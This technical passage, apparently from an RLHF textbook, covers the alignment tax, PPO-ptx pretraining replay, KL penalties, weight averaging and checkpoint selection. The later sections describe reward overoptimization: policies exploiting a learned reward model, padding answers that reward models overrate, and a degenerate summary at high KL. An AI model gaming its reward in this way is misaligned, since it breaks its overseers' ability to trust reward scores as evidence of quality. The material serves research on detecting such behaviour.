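The policy trains on the pretraining texts by predicting each next token, as it did in pretraining. It generates no responses to them, and the reward model doesn't score them. A standard run uses about two million of these texts.

The pretraining term behaves somewhat like a second KL penalty. Let D be the distribution of pretraining text, q the original pretrained model and π the policy. The average log-probability that the policy has lost on this text, compared with q, is

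KL(D‖π) − KL(D‖q).

If q imitated the text perfectly, it would equal D and the expression would reduce to KL(q‖π). The term therefore penalizes the policy for assigning low probability to text that the pretrained model would have written.

The ordinary penalty, weighted by β, compares the policy with the supervised model from which RL started, but only on the policy's own answers to RL prompts. If none of those prompts involves French, the policy could lose its ability to use French without increasing this penalty, but its loss would rise on any French in the pretraining text.

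### Why 27.8 means little by itself

The effect of γ depends on how long the pretraining gradient is relative to the PPO gradient. If the pretraining gradient is a hundredth as long, a γ of 27.8 scales it to about a quarter of the PPO gradient's length, and the reward still dominates the update. If the two are equally long before scaling, the same γ gives the pretraining text almost 28 times as much weight as the reward.

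Ordinary programming choices can change this balance by orders of magnitude. For a text of 2,000 tokens, code that sums the loss over tokens produces a gradient 2,000 times as large as code that averages it, so a γ of 27.8 with averaging would correspond to 0.0139 with summing. The right γ, like the right β, also depends on the reward's scale. If every reward doubled, γ would have to double to keep the same balance, unless the program normalizes rewards or advantages first.

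Because Adam rescales each update, a higher γ also reduces the share of each step that goes toward increasing the reward. Some of the reward lost at high γ may therefore be due to slower improvement rather than a lower maximum reward.

### The sweep over γ

A simple model shows why a useful range of γ might exist. Suppose that moving the weights a distance x in some direction raises the reward by gx and the pretraining loss by cx²/2, where g and c are constants. The combined objective is highest at x = g/(γc), where the reward has risen by g²/(γc) and the pretraining loss by g²/(2γ²c). Doubling γ therefore halves the gain in reward but cuts the rise in pretraining loss to a quarter. Real rewards aren't linear and training may stop before it converges, but raising γ can plausibly still shrink the rise in pretraining loss faster than the gain in reward.

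Ouyang and colleagues tried a range of γ values on the 1.3-billion-parameter policy and measured its performance on SQuADv2 and DROP, a reading test whose questions often require counting or arithmetic. A γ of 20 or more recovered the lost performance on both, though the two tasks were not equally sensitive to γ. As γ rose, validation reward, the reward model's score on prompts held out of training, fell, but human ratings hardly changed.

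The value of 27.8 worked well for policies of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. One likely reason is that all three trained against the same 6-billion-parameter reward model, so the scale of the reward stayed fixed. The same value may not work with a different reward model.

The validation reward that fell is only a proxy for human preference. People rated the answers about the same, so much of the lost reward may have had little value to them. But ratings on a scale of 1 to 7 could miss a small loss, and on prompts that customers had written for the original GPT-3, PPO-ptx did slightly worse at the larger model sizes.

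### How much pretraining text to use

The amount of pretraining text is a separate setting from γ. Ouyang and colleagues held γ constant and varied the number of pretraining texts per RL episode. If the program averages the gradient over texts, adding more texts makes the pretraining gradient less noisy without giving it more weight.

The noise matters because γ amplifies it along with the signal. If one text's gradient has noise variance σ², the weighted average over n texts has noise variance γ²σ²/n. With γ = 27.8, γ² is about 770, so n has to be large to keep the noise small. The second and third columns below follow from this formula and a minibatch of 64 answers.

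| Texts per RL episode | Texts per minibatch | Noise variance, relative to a ratio of 8 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 256 | 2 | Pretraining loss often rose throughout the run |
| 8 | 512 | 1 | Training took twice as long as without the text |
| 32 | 2,048 | 0.25 | Better human ratings in preliminary runs, but training took several times as long |

At a ratio of 4, the policy often got steadily worse at predicting pretraining text, even though part of every update was meant to improve those predictions. Noise is the likely cause, since γ was the same as in the other runs. If pretraining loss rises, using more text per update would be a better first remedy than raising γ, which would also amplify the noise.

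"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" uses eight pretraining examples per RL episode, a compromise between speed and pretraining loss. Doubling the length of RL training was practical because RL took far less computing than pretraining. The 175B PPO-ptx run took 60 petaflop/s-days, less than 2% of the 3,640 that went into GPT-3. The same ratio would be harder to justify in a project that uses a large share of its computing for RL.

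### What the text brought back

Ouyang and colleagues then compared the 175B models on public benchmarks, using few-shot prompts, which include several worked examples. The plain PPO and PPO-ptx policies both started from supervised models whose training data already included some pretraining text, so the comparison isolates the effect of adding it during RL. F1 measures word overlap between an answer and the correct one, and BLEU measures overlap between a translation and a reference translation. In HellaSwag, the model chooses which of four endings best continues a passage.

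| Benchmark | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (F1) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 | 101% |
| DROP (F1) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 | 74% |
| French–English translation (BLEU) | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 | 76% |
| HellaSwag (accuracy) | 0.791 | 0.759 | 0.820 | 191% |

PPO-ptx recovered all of PPO's loss on SQuADv2 and scored above GPT-3 on HellaSwag. The smaller policies followed the same pattern. Across the three sizes, PPO-ptx recovered 60% to 77% of PPO's losses on DROP and translation.

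The SQuADv2 and DROP results are slightly weaker evidence because the team used those two benchmarks to choose γ. Translation, HellaSwag and QuAC, which tests conversational question answering, are fairer tests. QuAC fell from 45.4 to 36.0 with PPO and recovered to 47.0 with PPO-ptx.

HellaSwag may have gained so much because its evaluation picks the ending to which the model gives the highest average log-probability per token, and the pretraining term trains the policy to assign high log-probabilities to text. Translation may have recovered less because GPT-3's pretraining data is overwhelmingly English, so few of the texts in any minibatch would have trained the policy on French.

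Plain PPO reduced scores mainly on reading comprehension and translation. Accuracy on SST, a test of classifying film reviews as positive or negative, stayed at 0.944, and accuracy on RTE, a test of whether one statement follows from another, rose from 0.614 to 0.711.

### Damage from before RL

The pretraining term did much less for DROP when the prompt contained no worked examples. In that zero-shot setting, GPT-3 scored 27.5 and the PPO-ptx policy scored only 15.2. Most of the loss probably arose before RL began, since a model given only supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations scored 15.8.

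The supervised model that scored 15.8 had trained on the demonstrations for 16 epochs. RL started from a different model, which had trained for two epochs with 10% pretraining text mixed in. The 15.8 therefore indicates how supervised training can affect the score, but the RL run may have begun at a different score.

Much of the zero-shot loss may also come from the form of the answers. With worked examples in the prompt, the same supervised model scored 35.9, slightly above GPT-3's 35.3, so it could evidently still read the passages and work out the answers. Without examples, a model trained on helpful demonstrations may reply in full sentences, and F1 penalizes the extra words. If the correct answer is "25 to 44" and the model writes a 12-word sentence containing it, recall is perfect but precision is 3/12, and F1 is 0.4.

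Answer format doesn't explain the whole alignment tax, because the plain PPO policy still scored only 27.8 on DROP when the prompt included worked examples. A developer can partly separate format problems from other losses by testing with and without examples. A gap that closes when the examples show the expected format is a smaller problem than one that remains.

Zero-shot SQuADv2 also recovered incompletely, from 43.7 with PPO to 59.9 with PPO-ptx, against 64.3 for GPT-3.

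### The cost in truthfulness

Mixing in pretraining text preserves GPT-3's faults as well as its abilities. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that can lead models to repeat popular misconceptions, such as that coughing can stop a heart attack. RLHF with plain PPO greatly increased the share of answers that were both true and informative, but adding pretraining text reversed some of that gain. In these tests, the prompt included six sample questions and answers.

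| Model size | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx | Share of PPO's gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B | 0.193 | 0.524 | 0.285 | 72% |
| 6B | 0.186 | 0.574 | 0.464 | 28% |
| 175B | 0.251 | 0.752 | 0.689 | 13% |

The 175B difference is small but probably real, at nearly three standard errors if we treat the two sets of answers as independent. At 1.3B, the pretraining term undid most of RLHF's improvement on this test.

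Misconceptions are common on the web, and the pretraining term rewards the policy for predicting web text as it is. Two bias tests support the idea that the term pulls the policy back toward GPT-3's behavior in general. On Winogender, which compares sentences that differ only in a gendered pronoun, Ouyang and colleagues measured how evenly each model divided its probability between the versions, with 1 meaning an even split. The 175B GPT-3 scored 0.735, the PPO policy 0.618 and the PPO-ptx policy 0.737. On CrowS-Pairs, a test of stereotypes, the scores were 0.410, 0.326 and 0.413. On both tests, the return to GPT-3's behavior was an improvement.

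The truthfulness result depends on the prompt. When the prompt included sample questions and told the model to answer "I have no comment" unless it was certain, the 175B model scored 0.588 with PPO and 0.315 with PPO-ptx. When the prompt had that instruction but no sample questions, it scored 0.382 with PPO and 0.494 with PPO-ptx. Across three model sizes and three prompts, PPO-ptx scored lower than PPO in seven of the nine comparisons.

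Larger models may lose less because they have more capacity to satisfy both objectives. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) shows that limited capacity makes some forgetting unavoidable in fine-tuning, even with replay (training again on earlier data). If the same limit applies in RL, a small policy cannot keep all of its old predictions and all of its new behavior. Tuning γ only on reading benchmarks would not show which behavior was lost.

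### Later model reports

Alibaba's first Qwen models also used a pretraining gradient during PPO, with β at 0.04. Bai, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Qwen Technical Report*, found that too large a coefficient on this gradient considerably impeded learning from the reward model, while too small a one barely reduced the alignment tax. They also needed far more pretraining data than PPO data, in line with InstructGPT's ratio of 8. They did not report the coefficients they tried, and applying those values to another setup would also require knowing how each loss was scaled. In their runs, the KL penalty was enough to counter the tax on common-sense and reading tests, so they needed pretraining text mainly for code and mathematics.

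The clearest recent use of such a term is in Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model from Moonshot AI. *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes adding an auxiliary "PTX loss" to the RL objective, computed on hand-selected, high-quality samples rather than random pretraining text. The loss was meant to keep the model from forgetting this data and from overfitting to the limited set of RL tasks.

Choosing the samples may avoid some of the drop in TruthfulQA performance seen with InstructGPT, since careful selection can exclude the web's misconceptions. But the loss term doesn't directly protect skills missing from the selected data, whereas random pretraining text covers a little of almost everything. The K2 team wrote that the loss substantially improved generalization across domains, but published neither its coefficient nor a comparison without it.

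Kimi K2 may have needed a fixed anchor more than InstructGPT did, because its RL objective penalizes changes from the previous policy rather than from a permanent reference model. Like frequent reference resets, this penalty limits how fast the policy drifts but not how far it drifts in total. The PTX loss provides a fixed anchor by training the policy on the same set of texts throughout the run.

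K2's successor, Kimi K2.5, has a similar RL objective, but *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) doesn't mention a PTX loss when describing it. This is weak evidence that Moonshot dropped the term, because the K2 report also left it out of the formula and described it separately.

Other developers replay old data in supervised fine-tuning instead. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a model built on Nemotron 3 Super, whose post-training data is public. Its developers combined some of that data with new examples written by the unmodified Nemotron, which let them target the skills they wanted to keep, such as chat and instruction following. For a policy that later goes through RL, this could prevent the kind of damage that InstructGPT's zero-shot DROP score suggests.

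### Whether RL still needs replay

Some recent evidence suggests that RL causes less forgetting than the InstructGPT results imply. *RL's Razor* (2025) compared dozens of models trained by supervised fine-tuning or by RL without a KL penalty. As the RL models improved on a new task, their scores on earlier benchmarks stayed nearly unchanged, while the scores of supervised models with similar gains dropped substantially. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) attributes RL's advantage mainly to training on the model's own answers, not to KL regularization.

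Both newer studies used rewards that only recorded success or failure. InstructGPT's policy was trained against a learned reward model on a broad mix of customer prompts, and it lost 18 points on SQuADv2 even though it learned from its own answers and had a KL penalty. The newer results therefore show that RL can preserve old skills without replay, but not that RLHF with a learned reward will.

Even when rewards are based on correct answers, RL can damage a skill far from the training task. In *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes images and text, on visual reasoning problems. In some runs they also replayed data on finding objects in images and reading printed text. Most runs had no KL penalty. The table shows results on two tests of perception, LISA (marking out a described object) and OCRBench v2 (reading text in images), and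 two tests of reasoning.

| Training | LISA | OCRBench v2 | MMMU-Pro | MathVerse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 65.1 | 39.5 | 25.6 | 26.3 |
| Reasoning only | 57.6 | 38.6 | 33.9 | 40.7 |
| Replay, equal weights | 65.2 | 38.1 | 31.9 | 36.1 |
| Replay, equal weights, with KL penalty (β = 0.01) | 65.1 | 39.6 | 29.6 | 34.0 |
| Replay, changing weights | 67.2 | 39.7 | 34.2 | 40.8 |

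Replay with equal weights prevented the loss on LISA but reduced the gain on MathVerse by about a third. Adding the KL penalty recovered the reading score but reduced the MathVerse gain by nearly half. The gains may be smaller partly because training on several kinds of data leaves room for fewer reasoning problems in the same number of steps.

The forgetting was narrow. Training on reasoning alone improved the model on several general tests, including MMBench, where its score rose from 71.8 to 77.8. The large drop was on LISA, which closely resembles the replayed object-finding data. The experiment is therefore good evidence that replay protects skills the replayed data exercises, but weaker evidence that it protects other skills. Equal-weight replay also failed to protect the reading score, even though the mix contained text-reading data.

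### Letting the weights change

A fixed γ is appropriate only if the right balance stays the same throughout training. Phan and colleagues found that some objectives converged up to three times as fast as others. Correct formatting, for instance, was easy to learn and soon stopped improving, while accuracy on reasoning problems continued to fluctuate. A fixed weight on formatting would keep emphasizing what the model had already learned.

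Their method, RECAP, tracks two numbers for each objective. The first, c, is the objective's average loss in the previous window of steps divided by its average in the current window, so it is above 1 while the loss is falling and near 1 once it levels off. The second, i, measures how much the loss fluctuates relative to its size. Each objective's weight is then proportional to

exp((c + i)/T),

with the temperature T set to 5. The program rescales the weights so that they average 1. Objectives that are still improving or still unstable get more weight.

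In the comparison above, the run with changing weights kept LISA above its starting level and matched the reasoning scores of the run without replay. The equal-weight run used the same data sampling and training settings, so the weights should account for the difference between the two weighted runs.

It is surprising that they could account for so much of it. After about 100 steps, c was near 1 for many of the objectives, while i ranged from about 0 for formatting to 0.3 for reasoning accuracy. At T = 5, reasoning therefore gets only exp(0.06), or about 1.06, times the weight of formatting. Even a c of 3 for one objective and 1 for another would produce a ratio of only about 1.5. Small differences early in training may have compounded, or some of the gain of almost five points on MathVerse may be variation between runs. Repeating the experiment with several random seeds would help distinguish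 between these explanations.

Replayed data can also alter how a model behaves on the main task. With RECAP, the model's written reasoning averaged about 27 words per question, compared with 67 after training on reasoning alone, without a loss in accuracy. Its answers therefore took less compute to generate.

### When the original data is unavailable

Most developers who start from a downloaded model don't have its pretraining data, but experiments in supervised fine-tuning suggest they may not need it. *Forgetting in Language Models* found that text generated by the model protected old abilities as well as real pretraining data did. The KL formula for the pretraining term suggests why: if the pretrained model closely imitates its training text, its samples come from nearly the same distribution. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025)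 found a similar result using a KL penalty and openly available web text instead of the original data.

The loss computed on the replayed text also matters. *Forgetting in Language Models* found that using KL to keep the model's predictions on that text close to the original model's prevented forgetting better than ordinary next-token prediction. The KL uses the original model's probabilities for every possible token, rather than only the token that came next. That should make each text more informative and the gradient less noisy. A noisy gradient was the weakness of InstructGPT's lower-compute data ratio. Applying this to PPO-ptx would mean replacing the log-probability term with a KL term on general text, which would also require running the original model on that text.

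Replay can even help with the new task. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) reports that Kotha and Liang (2026) made data from a new domain up to 2.06 times as efficient by replaying generic pretraining data while training on it. The benefit was larger when the original pretraining had included less of that domain. These results come from training on fixed texts, whereas RL rewards answers that the policy writes itself. In the InstructGPT sweep, the validation reward fell as the weight on pretraining text increased.

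## Can a KL penalty or a shorter run preserve capabilities instead?

Including pretraining text in RLHF makes each update take more compute, and many developers can't get the text their model was trained on. A stronger KL penalty or a shorter run would be simpler if either preserved the same abilities. Ouyang and colleagues tested the penalty on their 1.3-billion-parameter policy. They set γ to 0, which removes the pretraining term, and tried values of the KL coefficient β up to 2.0, 100 times their default. For these runs they used the pretrained GPT-3 model as the reference, so the penalty pulled the policy toward the model whose abilities they wanted to keep.

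Even the strongest KL penalty did not fix the losses on DROP and SQuAD. With worked examples in the prompt, the standard 1.3B policy trained with plain PPO scored 48.1 on SQuADv2 and 21.6 on DROP, compared with 58.9 and 25.4 for GPT-3. High values of β also significantly reduced the validation reward, so a developer relying on the penalty would have given up much of the benefit of RL and still lost reading ability.

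### What the penalty leaves free

Ouyang and colleagues concluded that the pretraining data itself is critical for keeping these abilities. A likely reason, though they did not test it, is that the penalty applies only to the policy's answers to RL prompts.

The mix of prompts makes this plausible. In the dataset for InstructGPT's reward model, which drew on the same kind of customer requests, 45.6% of prompts called for generated text such as stories. Only 4.5% called for answering a question from supplied text or extracting information from it, which SQuADv2 and DROP test.

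Suppose that moving the weights a distance x in some direction adds fx²/2 to the KL on RL prompts and hx²/2 to the KL on other text. If h is 50 times f, a move that adds 0.1 nats on the RL prompts adds 5 nats on the other text. Training on the other text penalizes the full 5 nats.

This probably isn't the whole explanation, because in the same simple model a large enough β would keep x near zero and protect every capability. The choice of reference model may explain the rest. RL normally started from a supervised model, which already differed from GPT-3. If these runs did too, a large β would have pushed the policy toward GPT-3's answers on the RL prompts instead of keeping it near its starting point, and this could have had its own side effects on reading tests. Ouyang and colleagues did not report the same sweep with the starting model as the reference, so an equally strong penalty toward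 that model might have done better.

### What a shorter run saves

In a separate experiment, the InstructGPT team trained the 1.3B policy with PPO-ptx for 512,000 episodes, twice the usual length, using three random seeds. The policy began above the GPT-3 baseline on DROP and SQuADv2 and ended slightly below it on both. Some of the alignment tax therefore builds up during training even when every update includes pretraining text, and a shorter run would have avoided part of it.

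Stopping at the usual 256,000 episodes had no downside here, because further training had not helped. Often, though, the developer has to choose between higher reward and preserved capabilities. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, measured both while training OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model, to be helpful and harmless. As the reward rose, scores on translation and reading comprehension kept falling, while scores on common-sense questions rose at first and fell later. Stopping when common-sense scores peak would therefore be too late to preserve translation ability.

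### Why the penalty was enough for Qwen

For Alibaba's first Qwen models, a much weaker penalty (β = 0.04) was enough to preserve performance on tests outside code and mathematics, including reading comprehension. Bai and colleagues limited this claim to their reward model and published no scores with and without the penalty, so the size of any remaining loss is unknown.

Both results could hold because the two projects differed in how far RL had to move the policy. GPT-3 had learned mainly from ordinary text, while Qwen's pretraining data included high-quality instructions, so the pretrained Qwen model may have needed less change to become a good assistant. The Qwen team also normalized rewards by their running mean, which changes the effective strength of β.

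Model size may matter too. Qwen's RLHF model had 14 billion parameters, about ten times as many as the InstructGPT policy in the β sweep, which gave it more capacity to retain old skills. The two teams may also have measured the tax against different baselines. Ouyang and colleagues compared their policies with the original GPT-3, so their measured loss included any damage from supervised fine-tuning. If the Qwen team used the supervised model as the baseline, that damage would be left out.

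The exception for code and mathematics fits the idea that a penalty protects the capabilities that the RL prompts exercise. It may also arise because one wrong symbol can ruin a program or a calculation, so a small drift in the model may lower scores more there than on a multiple-choice test of common sense.

### Does KL predict forgetting?

If KL from the starting model predicted lost ability, a developer could limit the tax by limiting KL. *RL's Razor* makes the strongest case for this link. It proposes that forgetting depends on KL measured on the new task's prompts, whatever the training method. If so, the developer wouldn't need data from the old tasks.

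The paper's most controlled test used a small image classifier. The researchers first trained it on two tasks, classifying handwritten digits as even or odd and recognizing items of clothing. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on the clothing. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so many different policies could solve the new task perfectly. They made roughly 500 runs per training method, counting intermediate checkpoints, and fitted a quadratic curve to predict forgetting from each of several measures of change.

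| Measure of change | Share of variance in forgetting explained |
|---|---|
| KL, averaged over the original model's outputs | 96% |
| KL, averaged over the trained model's outputs | 93% |
| Total variation distance between output distributions | 80% |
| Weight change, largest singular value | 58% |
| Change in internal activations (Euclidean distance) | 55% |
| Weight change, sum of absolute values | 34% |

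The usual RLHF penalty is the version in the second row, which did nearly as well as the best predictor.

A further experiment suggests that KL affects forgetting and doesn't just correlate with it. For each digit, the researchers calculated the correct labels that would move the classifier least in KL, then trained it on those labels with ordinary supervised learning. The classifier forgot even less than it did under RL. Supervised training on labels from an RL-trained model also matched RL's balance between learning and forgetting. Forgetting therefore depended more on the final distribution than on the training algorithm.

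The rule was weaker for language models. Across runs with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, KL explained 71% of the variance in forgetting. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* recommends KL as an estimate of forgetting and quotes the 96% figure, but that number comes from the image classifier. *RL's Razor* does not establish why drift on a new task should damage old skills, or whether the rule holds for the largest models.

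### A challenge to the rule

*Retaining by Doing* checked the rule on two other small models and found only a moderate correlation of 0.52 between KL and the average drop on other tasks. It compared RL with two kinds of supervised fine-tuning, one on the model's own correct answers and one on a larger model's. Some of the results are below, with drops in percentage points. MMLU tests general knowledge, and Countdown asks for an equation that reaches a target number.

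| Model and training task | Method | KL | Drop on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU | RL | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU | Supervised, own answers | 3.0 | 14.0 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | RL | 4.1 | 0.3 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | Supervised, own answers | 39.3 | 34.6 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | Supervised, larger model's answers | 48.4 | 28.9 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | RL | 70.6 | −0.6 |

One run dropped 14 points at a KL of 3, while another improved slightly at a KL of about 71. A KL limit learned from one task or model could therefore be far too loose or too strict for the next. Answer length may explain part of the mismatch, since KL adds up over tokens. Using the logarithm of KL reduces the influence of the huge Countdown values, but it raises the correlation across all 18 results only to about 0.62.

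The rule worked better within a single task. For both models and all three training tasks, RL had the lowest KL and the smallest drop. But in four of the six comparisons between the two supervised methods, the one with the larger KL forgot less. Each estimate used only 100 examples, so some of these reversals may be noise. KL could reliably be used to tell small drifts from very large ones, but not to rank the large drifts.

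In these experiments, RL with an explicit KL penalty (β = 0.05) and RL without one produced similar gains and similar forgetting, except when Llama models were trained to follow instructions. The policies barely forgot anything without the penalty, so it had little forgetting to prevent.

### Why a learned reward may cause more forgetting

The type of reward may explain why these policies forgot much less than InstructGPT's. *RL's Razor* shows that when a reward only marks answers as right or wrong, the policy closest to the original among those that always answer correctly keeps the correct answers in their original proportions and drops the rest. Its KL divergence from the original is ln(1/p), where p is the original model's chance of answering correctly. Under idealized conditions, policy-gradient training converges to this policy without a KL penalty.

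A learned reward gives different scores to acceptable answers, so training can keep raising the reward past that point. In the three-answer example from earlier, satisfying a rule that accepted only the good answer would require a KL of ln(1/0.30), or 1.2 nats. Maximizing the learned reward would eventually make the policy give the exploit every time, at a KL of ln(1/0.01), or 4.6 nats.

RL doesn't always keep the model close to the original, either. In simulations in *Retaining by Doing*, RL began to cause forgetting as the new behavior moved farther from anything the starting model already did. This supports the same explanation, but nobody has trained the same model with each kind of reward on the same prompts and compared the forgetting.

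### When a penalty has little effect

A KL penalty also gave almost no protection in a supervised fine-tuning experiment. In *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on long mathematical solutions, comparing ordinary fine-tuning, fine-tuning with a KL penalty, and a version that borrows PPO's clipping. IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions.

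| Training | Average on mathematics | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 38.0% | 73.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 48.0% | 54.4% |
| With KL penalty (coefficient 0.5) | 47.1% | 55.4% |
| With clipping | 47.0% | 73.0% |

The KL penalty recovered one of the 19.5 points lost on IFEval, while clipping recovered nearly all of them with similar results on mathematics. Zhu and colleagues tried only one penalty coefficient, and a larger one might have preserved more. The model also learned from another model's solutions instead of a reward, so the numbers don't carry over to RLHF. But they do show that including a penalty in the objective doesn't mean it is strong enough.

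Clipping relative to the original model throughout training kept IFEval at 76.5% but limited learning. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose only from 11.3% to 13.0%, whereas it reached 19.4% when the clipping reference was updated along with the model.

RL did not restore the instruction-following ability that the model lost during ordinary fine-tuning. After RL on mathematics, the ordinary fine-tuned model still scored only 53.9% on IFEval, while the model fine-tuned with clipping scored 73.7%. A developer who limits drift only during RL may therefore be starting with a model that has already lost the ability.

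### Averaging the weights after training

Lin and colleagues plotted reward against benchmark scores to compare several ways to reduce the tax. They trained OpenLLaMA-3B by repeatedly sampling several answers to each prompt and fine-tuning on the one with the highest reward. The methods they compared included early stopping, penalties on changes to the weights, penalties on changes to the outputs, and low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which restricts training to a small set of added parameters. All of them reduced the tax but also lowered reward.

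The best trade-off nearly always came from averaging the model's weights before and after RLHF. If θ₀ holds the weights before training and θ the weights afterward, the averaged model uses

(1 − w)θ₀ + wθ,

where w is between 0 and 1. The developer trains once and can then try many values of w without further training. Averaging also gave a better trade-off than PPO with a KL penalty.

One reason averaging could do better than early stopping is that it reduces noise more, though Lin and colleagues did not test this. If the gradient stays roughly constant, stopping halfway gives half the progress of the full run and half the squared distance due to noise. Averaging the first and last models equally gives the same progress but only a quarter of the full run's squared distance due to noise, because it halves the whole displacement. If random movement damages old skills without raising the reward,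 the averaged model should keep more of those skills at the same reward.

Lin and colleagues instead suggest that the two models may rely on partly different internal features, and that an averaged model can use both sets, which are unlikely to fail on the same input. Averaging should help most in the early layers, where tasks have the most in common. When they averaged only the first 8 of the model's 26 layers, both the reward and benchmark scores improved.

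They then gave the early, middle and late layers separate values of w. On Zephyr-7B-β, a model trained with DPO, this produced small gains without lowering any measure. The reading score rose from 37.5 to 38.9, the translation score from 36.6 to 37.2, and the win rate against GPT-4 from 8.1% to 9.3%.

Lin and colleagues recommended an average ratio of 0.2, which they found reduced the tax without hurting alignment. In their formula, that means four parts starting model to one part trained model. It is surprising that so little of the trained model would keep the full benefit, so trying several values is better than copying this one.

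Replaying pretraining data did better than weight averaging on reading comprehension but worse on common sense and translation. There was up to four times as much replayed text as RLHF data, but it covered only about 0.03% of the pretraining data, so it may have included few examples of some abilities. Averaging avoids this problem because it moves all the weights back toward the starting model, though it can't restore abilities the starting model had already lost.

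Most of these comparisons used the proxy reward to measure alignment, so they can't show whether averaging also reduces overoptimization. A lower proxy reward could even mean better answers if training had continued past the point where gold reward peaked.

### One KL budget for both harms

A single KL budget is a poor way to limit both overoptimization and the alignment tax. In InstructGPT's sweep of the KL coefficient β, a penalty strong enough to cut the reward sharply still did not prevent losses in reading comprehension. In Lin and colleagues' run, translation got worse while the reward was still rising, so a budget strict enough to protect translation could have stopped training long before the answers reached their best quality.

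The right KL budget also depends on different factors for overoptimization than for the alignment tax. A larger reward model moves the peak in gold reward to a higher KL, which would justify letting the policy drift farther. But there is no reason to expect a better reward model to make the policy forget less at that KL. A developer who raised the budget after improving the reward model could therefore get better answers and a larger alignment tax.

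KL is more useful for this purpose when the developer measures it on both RL prompts and general text. KL on RL prompts tracks how far optimization against the reward has gone, while KL on general text can show changes that don't appear on the RL prompts. Neither measure has a value that is safe for every model, so the developer still needs benchmark scores to determine how much drift a particular model can tolerate.

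The two measurements also help in choosing a remedy. If drift on general text grows and benchmark scores fall while people still prefer each new checkpoint, replaying pretraining text or averaging weights addresses the problem more directly than a stronger KL penalty on the RL prompts. If general abilities are stable but people like the answers less, more pretraining text is unlikely to help, and the run needs less optimization or a better reward model.

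## How is a checkpoint chosen when the proxy reward keeps rising?

A training program records the proxy reward at every step because it uses the reward to update the policy. If the proxy reward rises throughout the run, the checkpoint with the highest value is always the last one. Human ratings could show where quality peaked, but they cost too much to collect at every step. Cheaper substitutes, such as a second reward model or a judge model, have their own errors.

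Scoring the policy on held-out prompts with the same reward model can reveal overfitting but may not reveal overoptimization. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but worse on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy can earn high rewards on new prompts too, because the reward model makes the same mistakes there.

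The gap between the proxy reward and a better measure is also a poor guide to choosing a checkpoint. In the three-answer example, the gap widens from 0.03 at the start to 0.14 at t = 1 and 0.27 at t = 1.5, while the gold reward is still rising. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* adds that the gap's size depends on the proxy's units and zero point. A developer should therefore look for the peak in the better measure.

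### Human ratings of a few candidates

Ouyang and colleagues chose the final InstructGPT models from their learning-rate scans, keeping the checkpoints with the highest human ratings.

For the supervised models, the team chose checkpoints by the reward model's score, which predicted human preferences better than validation loss did. The score was more trustworthy for these models because the team had not trained them to maximize it.

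The first detailed measurements of overoptimization in a language model also came from human ratings. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained policies to summarize Reddit posts with different values of the KL coefficient β. Labelers then compared the policies' summaries with summaries written by people. Three policies trained against the same reward model had these KL divergences from the supervised model:

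| KL coefficient β | KL (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3.8 |
| 0.07 | 9.4 |
| 0.05 | 19.0 |

Halving β multiplied KL by five, close to the factor of four that the idealized formula gives for small shifts.

Light optimization against the reward model improved the summaries, but further optimization made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences. By a KL divergence of 250 nats, a policy summarized a post about a broken fridge as "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???"

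People can reject that policy without careful ratings, but checkpoints near the peak are much harder to tell apart. When Stiennon and colleagues themselves compared two samples from a single RL policy, they agreed with one another only about 65% of the time, against about 80% for the easiest comparisons. Collecting 2,500 comparisons for each of ten checkpoints would take 25,000 in all, and the same labeling effort could go into a better reward model.

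Finding the exact peak in true reward is rarely worth the extra ratings. Under the fitted RL law, missing the peak's distance from the initial policy by 20% loses only 2% or 3% of the gain. A developer can first have people rate a few widely spaced checkpoints, then spend the remaining budget on checkpoints near the best one.

Human ratings are imperfect too. The trained policies wrote longer summaries, and adjusting for length lowered their preference rate by about 5 points. Raters' standards may also drift during a project. To check for this, the team included comparisons between the supervised model's summaries and the human-written ones in most batches of work.

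### Scoring with a second reward model

A second reward model can expose some of the first one's errors without any new labels. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic researchers

1. split their preference comparisons into two halves;
2. trained one reward model on each half;
3. optimized the policy against the first model;
4. scored the policy's answers with the second model throughout training.

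The zero point of a reward model is arbitrary, so they also subtracted each model's average score on a common set of held-out samples.

The reward model used for training and the second reward model gave closely matching scores until about 150,000 training samples, after which the first gave higher scores. The second model's score can keep rising for some time after the two diverge, so the natural choice with this method is the checkpoint where that score peaks, rather than where the scores diverge.

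Comparing two reward models' scores does not reveal errors the models share. Suppose the first model's score is g + s + e₁ and the second's is g + s + e₂, where g is true quality, s is the shared error, and e₁ and e₂ are the separate errors. The gap between the scores is e₁ − e₂, so the shared error cancels however large it is. For example, suppose the policy starts padding its answers. If this lowers true quality by 1 point and both models overrate the padding by 3 points, both scores rise by 2 points, and the second score wrongly suggests that the answers improved.

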